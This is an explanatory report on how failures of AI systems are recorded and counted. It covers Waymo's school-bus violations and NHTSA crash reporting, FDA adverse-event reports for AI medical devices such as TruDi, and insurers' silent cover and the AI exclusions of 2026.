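Counting violations can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. It gave Austin dates, places and video, and gave NHTSA a reason to ask for a recall. But the count combines different kinds of failure. The recall report explains why some cars stopped and then drove on. The district's transport director said that some cars had not stopped at all, and in January a car drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall.

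Waymo accounts for a tiny share of the little over 7,000 illegal passes that Austin's school buses record each year, but its violation rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many stopped buses its cars met there. Comparing its cars with 7,000 separate drivers is also flawed because they all run versions of the same software, so their 24 violations resemble repeat offences by one driver. The district mails each citation to the registered owner and credits the fines with reducing repeat offences. At $300 each, 24 tickets come to $7,200.

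A recall has to name a defect, and Waymo's explained the August software change better than any number of tickets could. But the recall process treats a defect as closed once the company has fixed it. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem, and expects the NTSB to take one to two years to finish its final report. The NTSB's investigation could cover causes the recall did not, including the remote agent's working conditions.

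### Crashes that must be reported

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must promptly report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, injure a pedestrian or deploy an airbag. For automated driving systems, they report lesser crashes monthly. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for serious crashes from one day to five, and ended the reporting requirement for minor crashes of automated vehicles with damage below $1,000.

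NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the description of what happened as confidential business information. Tesla did this for years, so readers could learn the date, city and speed of a crash but not what the software had done. The order also depends on companies reporting honestly. Cruise reported the San Francisco crash the next day, as required, but left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

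The order does not cover events without a crash. Tesla had to report a car that hit a tree stump at 2 mph, but Waymo did not have to report one that drove past a school bus with a student in the road. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) gives a report under the order as the prompt. For the school bus incidents, the agency had to rely on the media. According to NHTSA, its investigation of how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, which it closed after the recall, began with two crash reports under the order and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. In aviation, pilots can report near misses confidentially. A robotaxi has no pilot, so the nearest substitute is the company's logs, which the order does not require unless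 there is a crash.

### A "clear pattern" around emergency vehicles

NHTSA took a different approach in July 2026, when its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry that driverless cars showed a "clear pattern" of interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. They had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Morrison calls this a "functional insufficiency", the term Koopman had applied to Cruise.

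NHTSA grouped the events by what the cars could not do, wrote to the whole industry and scheduled meetings for the same month. It had taken years to group Tesla's Autopilot crashes in this way. If the agency had treated each blocked fire engine as a parking offence, it would have sent the problem to a city's traffic department, and each company could have dismissed its own cases as odd. But the letter named no companies and identified no specific incidents, so engineers outside the agency could not study the cases behind the pattern or judge how often they occur.

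NHTSA also began work on rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. After the Tempe crash, NHTSA had objected to compulsory safety reports because developers had not agreed on how to evaluate them. Objective tests would address that objection, and manufacturers would know in advance whether a car passes.

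Tests work best for situations that people have already thought of. A test for stopping at school buses is easy to imagine now, but Cruise's engineers would probably not have proposed one with a pedestrian thrown from the next lane. The same push aims to remove rules written for human drivers, including the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive. Removing those rules is reasonable in itself, but it makes the tests more important.

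### The developers' case for fleet-wide learning

Waymo can argue that it did what critics of automation usually ask for. It noticed a rising rate of school-bus events through its own monitoring, found the cause within weeks and updated the whole fleet in 12 days. No driving school could retrain thousands of human drivers that way. Waymo's published crash statistics show far fewer injuries per mile than for human drivers, and an insurer's study of claims also found that its cars did better. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company claims "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses.

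Fast updates also carry a risk, since Waymo's August release spread a new fault through the fleet just as the November release spread the correction. Waymo's safety statistics are also disputed. Walford reports a Hunter College analysis that puts Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Such crashes are rare enough that the choice of cities and comparison drivers can change the result. Even a favourable crash rate is little evidence of how safely the cars behave around school buses, where the law requires a stop because a child may step out.

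Waymo responded more cautiously to another problem. After its cars drove through construction zones at speed in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). In Austin, it had kept driving during school hours while violations continued. The district had asked for a lot, since its request would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, but the freeway restriction shows that Waymo could limit where its cars drove before it had a software fix.

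## AI in medical devices: sinus surgery navigation and the FDA's report categories

When a medical device containing AI goes wrong, the public record is often a short form that the manufacturer sent to the FDA. These forms were the main public evidence in a dispute over whether AI had made a sinus surgery navigation system more dangerous.

### TruDi before and after machine learning

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, when the device had been on the market for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

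The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. The same surgeon treated both, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the system. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon, according to his records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to get the AI to market and accepted a goal of 80% accuracy for part of the system. Reuters could not verify the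 allegations because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Integra is largely right about the reports, but they also cannot rule out that the AI was at fault. The FDA cautions that its device reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same event more than once and cannot establish blame on their own.

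### Where the position on the screen comes from

TruDi uses a magnetic sensor to locate an instrument. Its curette, a scraping tool, has the sensor at the tip, and the system displays the tip's location over a scan taken before surgery, according to a regulatory summary on the site of the consultancy Innolitics. TruDi uses machine learning separately, in two planning and navigation features called TruSeg and TruPath (Acclarent launch announcement, PR Newswire, 2022). The software marks out parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

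Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed the instrument tip in the wrong position. This could happen without any error by the AI if the sensor was badly calibrated or the scan did not line up with the patient's head. The AI could still mislead a surgeon by drawing a bad path, and adding it meant changing software that also displays the instruments.

The same symptom had more than one cause in Acclarent's recalls. In November 2021, a month after it publicised the AI features, the company recalled 1,543 suction instruments for incorrect calibration. The notice, republished by RegDataLab (2021), lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible consequences. In September 2023 Acclarent recalled 141 TruDi systems because they could display the curette tip in the wrong position. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design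 Change" and does not mention AI. Ralph and Fernihough were having balloon procedures, so neither recall directly explains their injuries.

The 2023 recall completed the four stages for Acclarent, which replaced the faulty software with a new version. But the public notice does not identify the design change, so a rival company could not check its own system for the same mistake.

Inaccurate navigation was also an old problem. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (June 2017) passed on FDA advice that surgeons check accuracy repeatedly during an operation by touching a recognisable landmark in the patient's body with the instrument and comparing the instrument's real position with the displayed one. That advice applies whether or not the system contains AI. However, *Incident 1436* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, classifies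 Ralph's operation as an AI incident and lists TruPath among the implicated systems, though it marks the claims as alleged.

### A hundred reports from an unknown number of operations

Some news outlets turned the comparison into a causal claim. Gadget Review's *AI Enters the Operating Room* reported that the AI upgrade had "triggered" a 1,250% increase in injury reports. The figure apparently comes from dividing 100 by 8, which gives 12.5, but an increase from 8 to 100 is 1,150%. The figure also counts malfunctions as injuries.

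The two periods also differ in length. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is about 25 a year, a ninefold increase. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change, but neither Reuters nor Integra gave the number of operations. Use of a young product is likely to grow, although ninefold growth is a lot to assume. The recalls and publicity may also have prompted more reports.

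Adverse event reports are easier to interpret when the number of operations is known, as it is for surgical robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 FDA reports from 2000 to 2013. Nancy Leveson, who had studied the Therac-25 accidents, was a co-author. The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, so by this measure robotic surgery became neither clearly safer nor clearly more dangerous. Total reports per operation rose, reaching about one per 100 operations in 2013.

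These rates depend on the manufacturer's own figures for the number of operations, and the researchers treat them as lower bounds because hospitals and companies do not report everything. TruDi's public reports do not contain enough information for even this calculation. An investigator would also need to know which software version each surgeon was using and whether the AI features were on.

### Malfunction, injury or death

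The FDA keeps medical device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

Each report has an event type of malfunction, injury or death. The reporter also chooses problem codes from a hierarchy that runs from general terms to specific ones. Under FDA guidance, reporters should choose the most specific terms that fit, and they may choose several.

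Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well this system works for AI. They linked 943 MAUDE reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. Reporters had filed 91% of these reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may simply report more diligently, so the high counts don't show that these products are the worst. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

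The table gives the share of reports in which a basic field was empty or marked "No information".

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Babic and colleagues' counts for health professionals, 610 of 943, come to 65% rather than 73%, but either figure is well above the 43% for devices in general. Gaps in the reports matter more for AI because its accuracy can depend on where it is used and who uses it. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill these gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote that one user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

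The event type can also mislead. Only two reports in the sample were filed as deaths, and the text of both indicates that the device was not involved. In another case, from January 2019, a patient tested negative on HeartFlow Analysis, a heart test. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result was a false negative. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the mistake to an analyst rather than its software.

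Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category here because the device did not cause the harm. But the FDA's rules list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, so HeartFlow had good reason to file, and the label correctly describes what happened to the patient. The label becomes misleading when people count event types as if they were causes. The company's explanation was not independently checked, and "an analyst's mistake" leaves open whether the software made that mistake easy.

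The researchers suggest independently investigating serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would be impractical for two million reports a year, but their sample contains only 86 injuries and deaths over 14 years, so the FDA could start with AI devices. The number of cases will grow as hospitals use more of these devices.

### A failure that no single patient reveals

An AI device can also be badly wrong without any one patient's case proving it. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. If the device were accurate, about 80 would. This mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often the disease occurs is called miscalibration.

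The device gave each of the 70 healthy patients a 20% chance of being healthy, so no single one of these outcomes is surprising. A doctor who saw three such patients in a row would have reason to be suspicious, since the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the patients may be in different hospitals, and each doctor may see only one.

If the 80% figure were right, and each patient's case were independent of the others, the expected number of healthy patients would be 100 × 0.2 = 20. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number would vary by chance, would be √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Seventy patients were healthy, which is 12.5 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is not a credible explanation.

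MAUDE would probably contain none of this. Doctors might order unnecessary tests for the 70 healthy patients, but nobody would have a death, a serious injury or an obvious breakdown to report. To find the problem, somebody has to collect many patients' predictions and outcomes and compare them. The same is true when a device is accurate overall but less accurate for one age group or race.

### When patients or diseases change

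A device can also become inaccurate after the FDA has cleared it, even if nobody changes its software. Suppose the device has learned to estimate P(y | x), the probability that a patient has a disease (y) given characteristics such as age, weight and test results (x).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of patients, while P(y | x) stays the same. Babic and colleagues give the example of a glucose monitor developed with obese younger men and then used by older men who are not obese. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the monitor's original data, though still correct, include too few patients like its new users.

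Concept drift is a change in P(y | x) itself, so patients with the same characteristics now have a different risk. For example, a new preventive treatment might cut the disease from 80 to 30 cases per 100 patients with the same test results. A device trained on the earlier patients would still predict 80%, the same failure as in the calibration example. More of the original data would not help, because those data are now misleading.

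Neither kind of change has an event date or fits the usual idea of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in a device's training data or the conditions of its use. They also want manufacturers to check whether the device gives similar patients similar answers. Manufacturers could do some of this from their own records, but the researchers acknowledge that a company may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. Hospitals have that information and the outcomes needed to check the device's predictions.

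Few AI devices have had a thorough test of whether they help patients. Of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

### Is "use problem" a finding?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for early signs that a device would be recalled. They followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 (4.8%) of which were recalled. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries and recorded the kinds of problem reported for each device.

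Usage problems were the most common kind among the recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, but software problems affected 11 and problems with the device's output affected 10. Across all 903 devices, software problems were more common than usage problems, at 38 devices against 31. The researchers estimate that a usage problem multiplied a device's risk of recall by 3.3, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could plausibly be nil or very large.

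Ren and colleagues' method cannot establish the claim in their summary that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". It records whether anyone had reported a usage problem for a device and whether the device had a recall, but not whether the problem led to the recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source.

"Use problem" is sometimes the right finding. One glucose monitor user had used expired test strips, and another realised that "it was his own mistake". MAUDE's categories also do not always favour the manufacturer. Babic and colleagues found that many reports filed as malfunctions, a category that attributes the fault to the device, described errors by technicians or analysts.

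In other cases, attributing an incident to user confusion may hide a design problem. At least 16 reports alleged that heart monitors made by Medtronic, a large device company, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal event, that nobody was harmed, and that some of the incidents involved how the data were displayed, not the AI. Medtronic declined to explain each incident fully. If the confused users were misreading that display, their confusion is also a problem with the display, which Medtronic can change.

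Babic and colleagues describe a purer case, in which a device reports the risk of diabetes as log odds. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. An 80% risk is a log odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, and a 50% risk is 0. A busy doctor could easily take a score of 0 to mean no risk. The algorithm would have worked correctly, and a reporter might choose a usage code, but displaying "50%" would be a much better fix than retraining each doctor who made the mistake.

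Some problems coded as usage may also be cases of covariate shift. Ren and colleagues suggest that use-related problems can arise when a hospital deploys a device in a setting different from the one it was made for. In that case the hospital has used the device unexpectedly, but the developer may never have tested how far its results carry over. So the researchers draw a lesson about clinical evidence rather than careless users. A version of their abstract in a University of Bern repository, listed under Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), calls the same category "incorrect use", which loses some of this point.

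An investigator cannot distinguish these cases using the code alone and would need to know what the user saw, what was in the instructions and whether other users had made the same mistake.

Recalls are also an incomplete measure of failure. An earlier study, described by Reuters, linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. It excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). A company that corrects an algorithm in a routine update therefore looks safer in such a study than one that labels the same correction a recall.

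### What reporters choose when no code fits

The website BEUDAMED compiles the FDA's open data by type of device, which gives some idea of how reporters use the problem codes. Its *PSUR Report* (2026) lists 420 reports about sinus navigation systems from all manufacturers in the two years to June 2026, compared with 414 in the previous two years. Reporters filed 404 of the 420 as malfunctions, 15 as injuries and one as a death. These are some of the problem codes they chose, in simplified wording. One report can have several codes.

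| Problem code | Times used |
|---|---|
| Wrong or imprecise readings | 93 |
| Problem with an application program | 75 |
| Problem with the display | 74 |
| Problem with how someone used the device | 30 |
| Problem with computer software | 9 |

None of the 15 most common codes refers to AI. A reporter who saw an instrument in the wrong place on the screen could reasonably choose the code for wrong or imprecise readings whether the cause was the sensor, the scan or an algorithm. The international list that Ren and colleagues used also puts ordinary programs and AI under one software heading. Reuters found that at least 115 of 1,401 reports about AI devices mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may have been unrelated to software, or their writers may have been unable to tell.

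When no term on the list adequately describes a problem, reporters can use the code "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available". According to the FDA definition in CISMeF's *Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available*, they must use it only as a last resort and should write down the term they would have preferred, which helps the agency decide whether to add a new one. The code replaced "Other", which an archived FDA page describes as overused and a source of "noise".

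The code is therefore a useful sign that the categories have fallen behind the devices. For software that calculates drug doses, it appears in 10 of 598 reports over the two years to June 2026, according to BEUDAMED. For sinus navigation, it is not among the 15 most common codes, so reporters used it nine times at most. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, so a code used in only one report in 500 would still appear in more than 4,000. A large total would not by itself show trouble with AI, because the code covers every kind of device, from catheters to scanners. Reading the terms that reporters asked for would be more informative.

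The code for unlisted problems also depends on reporters noticing that no other code fits. Most reporters will choose the code for wrong readings when an algorithm is miscalibrated, because it fits well enough, so the people who maintain the list never learn of the mismatch.

### Repairs under way

In February 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published guidance on choosing problem codes. It has also issued a 2026 edition of the code list. Better guidance should make reports more consistent, but it will not give reporters information they don't have.

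The FDA is also replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for drugs, devices and other products. It planned to move the device reports in May 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide, the new system is meant to provide data in near real time and will no longer support some of the old codes. Analysts will be able to see reports sooner, but faster publication won't supply locations missing from the reports or the number of operations that went well.

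On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, president of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, announced that the FDA had given the nonprofit a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the aim is to measure a device's performance over time in the places where clinicians use it. This could detect both miscalibration and drift. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI, and has begun receiving reports.

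Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital may require a doctor to look at every X-ray that an AI has read, but brief glances do not show how often reviewers catch serious errors. He wanted hospitals to decide beforehand what reviewers must check and who may switch a device off. With such rules, an investigator could ask whether a "use problem" came from one person's lapse or from a task that nobody had defined.

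The FDA has fewer specialists for this work than it had two years ago. FDA insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for assessing such devices were laid off or left after the government's cost-cutting in early 2025. The health department replied that the agency still applies the same rigorous standards and continues to recruit. ECRI can supply some outside expertise, but it needs hospitals to track patients' later outcomes, including those of patients whom a device had classified as healthy. Schabacker said ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and gave no timetable.

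## Insurers: AI losses under existing policies and the exclusions of 2026

A wrong diagnosis that nobody reports to the FDA may still reach an insurer if the patient sues the doctor. Insurers pay for many failures that regulators never see, so their files could be a good source of lessons about AI. But the files seldom record whether AI was involved. In 2026 more insurers began to mention AI in their policies, mostly to exclude it.

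### How AI drops out of the file

Insurers sell policies and set premiums by line of business, such as motor, professional liability, product liability or cyber, so they file claims by line too. The claims handler then records a familiar cause, works out who was liable and calculates the cost. Suppose a car on Autopilot hits a parked van. The driver is usually liable whether the software was on or off, so the handler can settle the claim as a collision with a parked vehicle without asking about Autopilot. That label is enough to pay the van's owner, but Tesla can't learn from it whether Autopilot was involved.

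Silent cover is cover for a risk that the policy neither names nor excludes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI loss can fit several lines of insurance. An invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, while a faked video of an executive looks like fraud. The AI may have caused the loss or only been part of the background.

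Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. They warn that this leads to mispriced premiums and legal disputes, and that insurers miss the chance to learn from AI losses because nobody separates them from other losses or builds up expertise in them. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and gains if insurers worry about silent cover. But insurers themselves have admitted that they lack data. In 2025 the trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London surveyed 144 people in its market and found that most answers were based on opinion. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS, the trade body explained that insurers collect little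 information about how customers use AI.

### NotPetya and silent cyber

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and disabled computers around the world. The American drug maker Merck said the malware had damaged about 40,000 of its machines, and claimed $1.4 billion under "all risks" property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts by governments, because the United States had attributed the attack to Russia's military.

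A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, reasoning that the war exclusion meant traditional warfare and that the insurers had known about cyberattacks for years without changing the wording. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The snack maker Mondelez had settled a similar dispute over a $100 million claim in 2022.

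In July 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers to make clear in every policy whether they covered cyber losses. The rule took effect for property policies in January 2020 and for the remaining lines in stages until mid-2021. It made cover clearer but not more common, because insurers could comply by excluding cyber losses altogether.

### What a separate category taught insurers

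Once insurers sold cyber cover separately, they could count its policies, premiums and losses. They also came to require similar basic protections, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2021, several large insurers formed a company called CyberAcuView to pool their data.

Trout and colleagues argue that careful insurers reduced losses. They compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims. The best quarter of large American cyber insurers averaged 29%, and the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020. But a low loss ratio can also come from high prices or from customers who were safer to begin with. Similarly, a German survey found that losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy, but companies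 that buy insurance may also take more care.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware and doubled or tripled many premiums afterwards. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want missing safeguards recorded, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. When that happened, insurers could not learn from investigations they had paid for.

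### The wording of the AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced optional amendments to commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy against claims that they injured someone or damaged property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three:

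- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

All three exclusions concern harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to draft a safety checklist, then leaves the barrier around a trench open, and a passer-by falls in. The insurer could dispute the claim because of the checklist.

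The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors, professionals and people who manage money for others. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation might be enough for Berkley to refuse a claim. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that content from someone else was AI-generated.

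More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, one of the largest insurers, said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, a Verisk executive who had helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 "records" of generative AI exclusions in force. A month later, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still found no clear standard. The exclusions had begun to spread, but silent cover remained common.

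### What an exclusion does to the evidence

The Verisk executive argued that exclusions let insurers keep customers they might otherwise turn away. Clear wording could also prevent another dispute like Merck's. But John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

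An insurer that refuses a claim under an AI exclusion normally has to prove that the exclusion applies, so some disputes will produce evidence about what the AI did. But customers who know about the exclusion have a reason not to mention AI, and may not file a claim. Under Berkley's wording, the insurer may not need to establish whether anyone used AI.

OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other large developers offer similar terms, and these terms make an exception for some copyright claims. CSIS reports that even large customers accept the caps because there are so few suppliers. When insurance doesn't cover a loss, the loss therefore mostly stays with the business that used the AI, and the developer has little financial reason to study it.

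### Policies written for AI

Other insurers cover AI by name. Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays when a system performs below an agreed level. The start-up Armilla covers AI errors up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Some British insurers now include AI explicitly in their ordinary policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

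An insurer that sells such a policy has to find out after a loss whether the AI failed, and has a reason to test it beforehand. AIUC's standard, for example, requires AI agents to pass performance tests every quarter. These policies are still small and often narrow. One from AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own models but excludes companies that use services like ChatGPT, even though those companies are the least able to inspect the model.

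Trout and colleagues also recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, because three developers supply over 80% of the market and one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. The exclusion makes sense for protecting insurers' solvency, but it would remove their financial interest in the errors that only those developers can fix. Enforcing it would at least require detailed logs, since without them, as the researchers acknowledge, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's bad configuration.

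### One missed tumour under three policies

Suppose a radiologist uses software that marks suspicious spots on lung scans. It marks nothing on one scan, and the radiologist agrees. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan, and the patient sues.

| Policy | What determines payment | What the file probably records |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's malpractice cover | Whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour | Missed cancer diagnosis |
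| Software maker's product liability cover | Whether a defect in the software contributed | Alleged product defect, if anyone pursues the maker |
| Hospital's AI performance cover | Whether the software missed more tumours than agreed | The software's miss rate |

The malpractice insurer will probably pay, and "missed cancer diagnosis" is a fair label because the radiologist had the scan and made the final decision. The insurer could try to recover money from the software maker, but one missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect. The performance policy could pay once the software had missed more tumours than agreed, even if no patient had sued, provided the hospital had followed its patients long enough to count the misses.

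If the malpractice insurer had adopted Berkley's exclusion, the radiologist might have no cover, and would have a reason to play down the software's role. If the software maker's policy included ISO's product exclusion, the parties might dispute whether marking a spot on a scan counts as creating "content or responses". Software that drafts the radiologist's written report fits that definition more clearly. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that, as of July, no leading court case had settled how to read the new exclusions.

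### Motor insurance and the right to recover

In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the motor insurer pay first when an insured car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself. Victims, including the person in the driver's seat, do not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. By contrast, the victims of the Key Largo crash needed a jury trial six years later to establish Tesla's share of the fault.

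The British rule gets victims paid quickly and gives the insurer, which has money and expertise, a reason to investigate the software. But an insurer will not hire a software expert for a small claim such as a dented door, and it could settle with the manufacturer without publishing anything. The rule does not cover driver assistance, so a crash like the one in Key Largo would still begin as a claim against the driver.

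Robotaxi claims are easier to study because one company operates the whole fleet. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared Waymo's liability claims with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Their first study, in 2023, covered only 3.8 million Waymo miles. The 2024 study covered 25.3 million:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
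|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If claims occur at random, a fleet with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 claims could plausibly have had two, so the real reduction could be as low as about 72%, which would still be a large improvement. Waymo helped conduct the study, but Swiss Re supplied the comparison data and has a financial interest in getting claim rates right.

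The study is also quickly becoming outdated. Waymo's cars drove two million miles a week in late 2025, enough to cover the study's entire distance in about 13 weeks, and they now run newer software. The release that made some cars pass stopped school buses came in August 2025, after the study.

Claims data would not have revealed that fault anyway. A liability claim normally requires an injury or damage and someone who seeks payment for it. Claims therefore measure harm better than a list of crashes, which includes those that other drivers caused. But they leave out near misses, traffic violations, and harm to victims who never seek payment. They can also take years to settle, and both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the study appeared. A claim file may contain enough information to decide who pays for a crash without identifying the software error.

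### Can insurers force developers to learn?

Insurers have improved safety before. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting malpractice insurers' closed claims to find common causes. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cut deaths from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, while doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Some of the drop in deaths must have had other causes, since the comparison starts before the project did. American car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings led manufacturers to redesign their cars.

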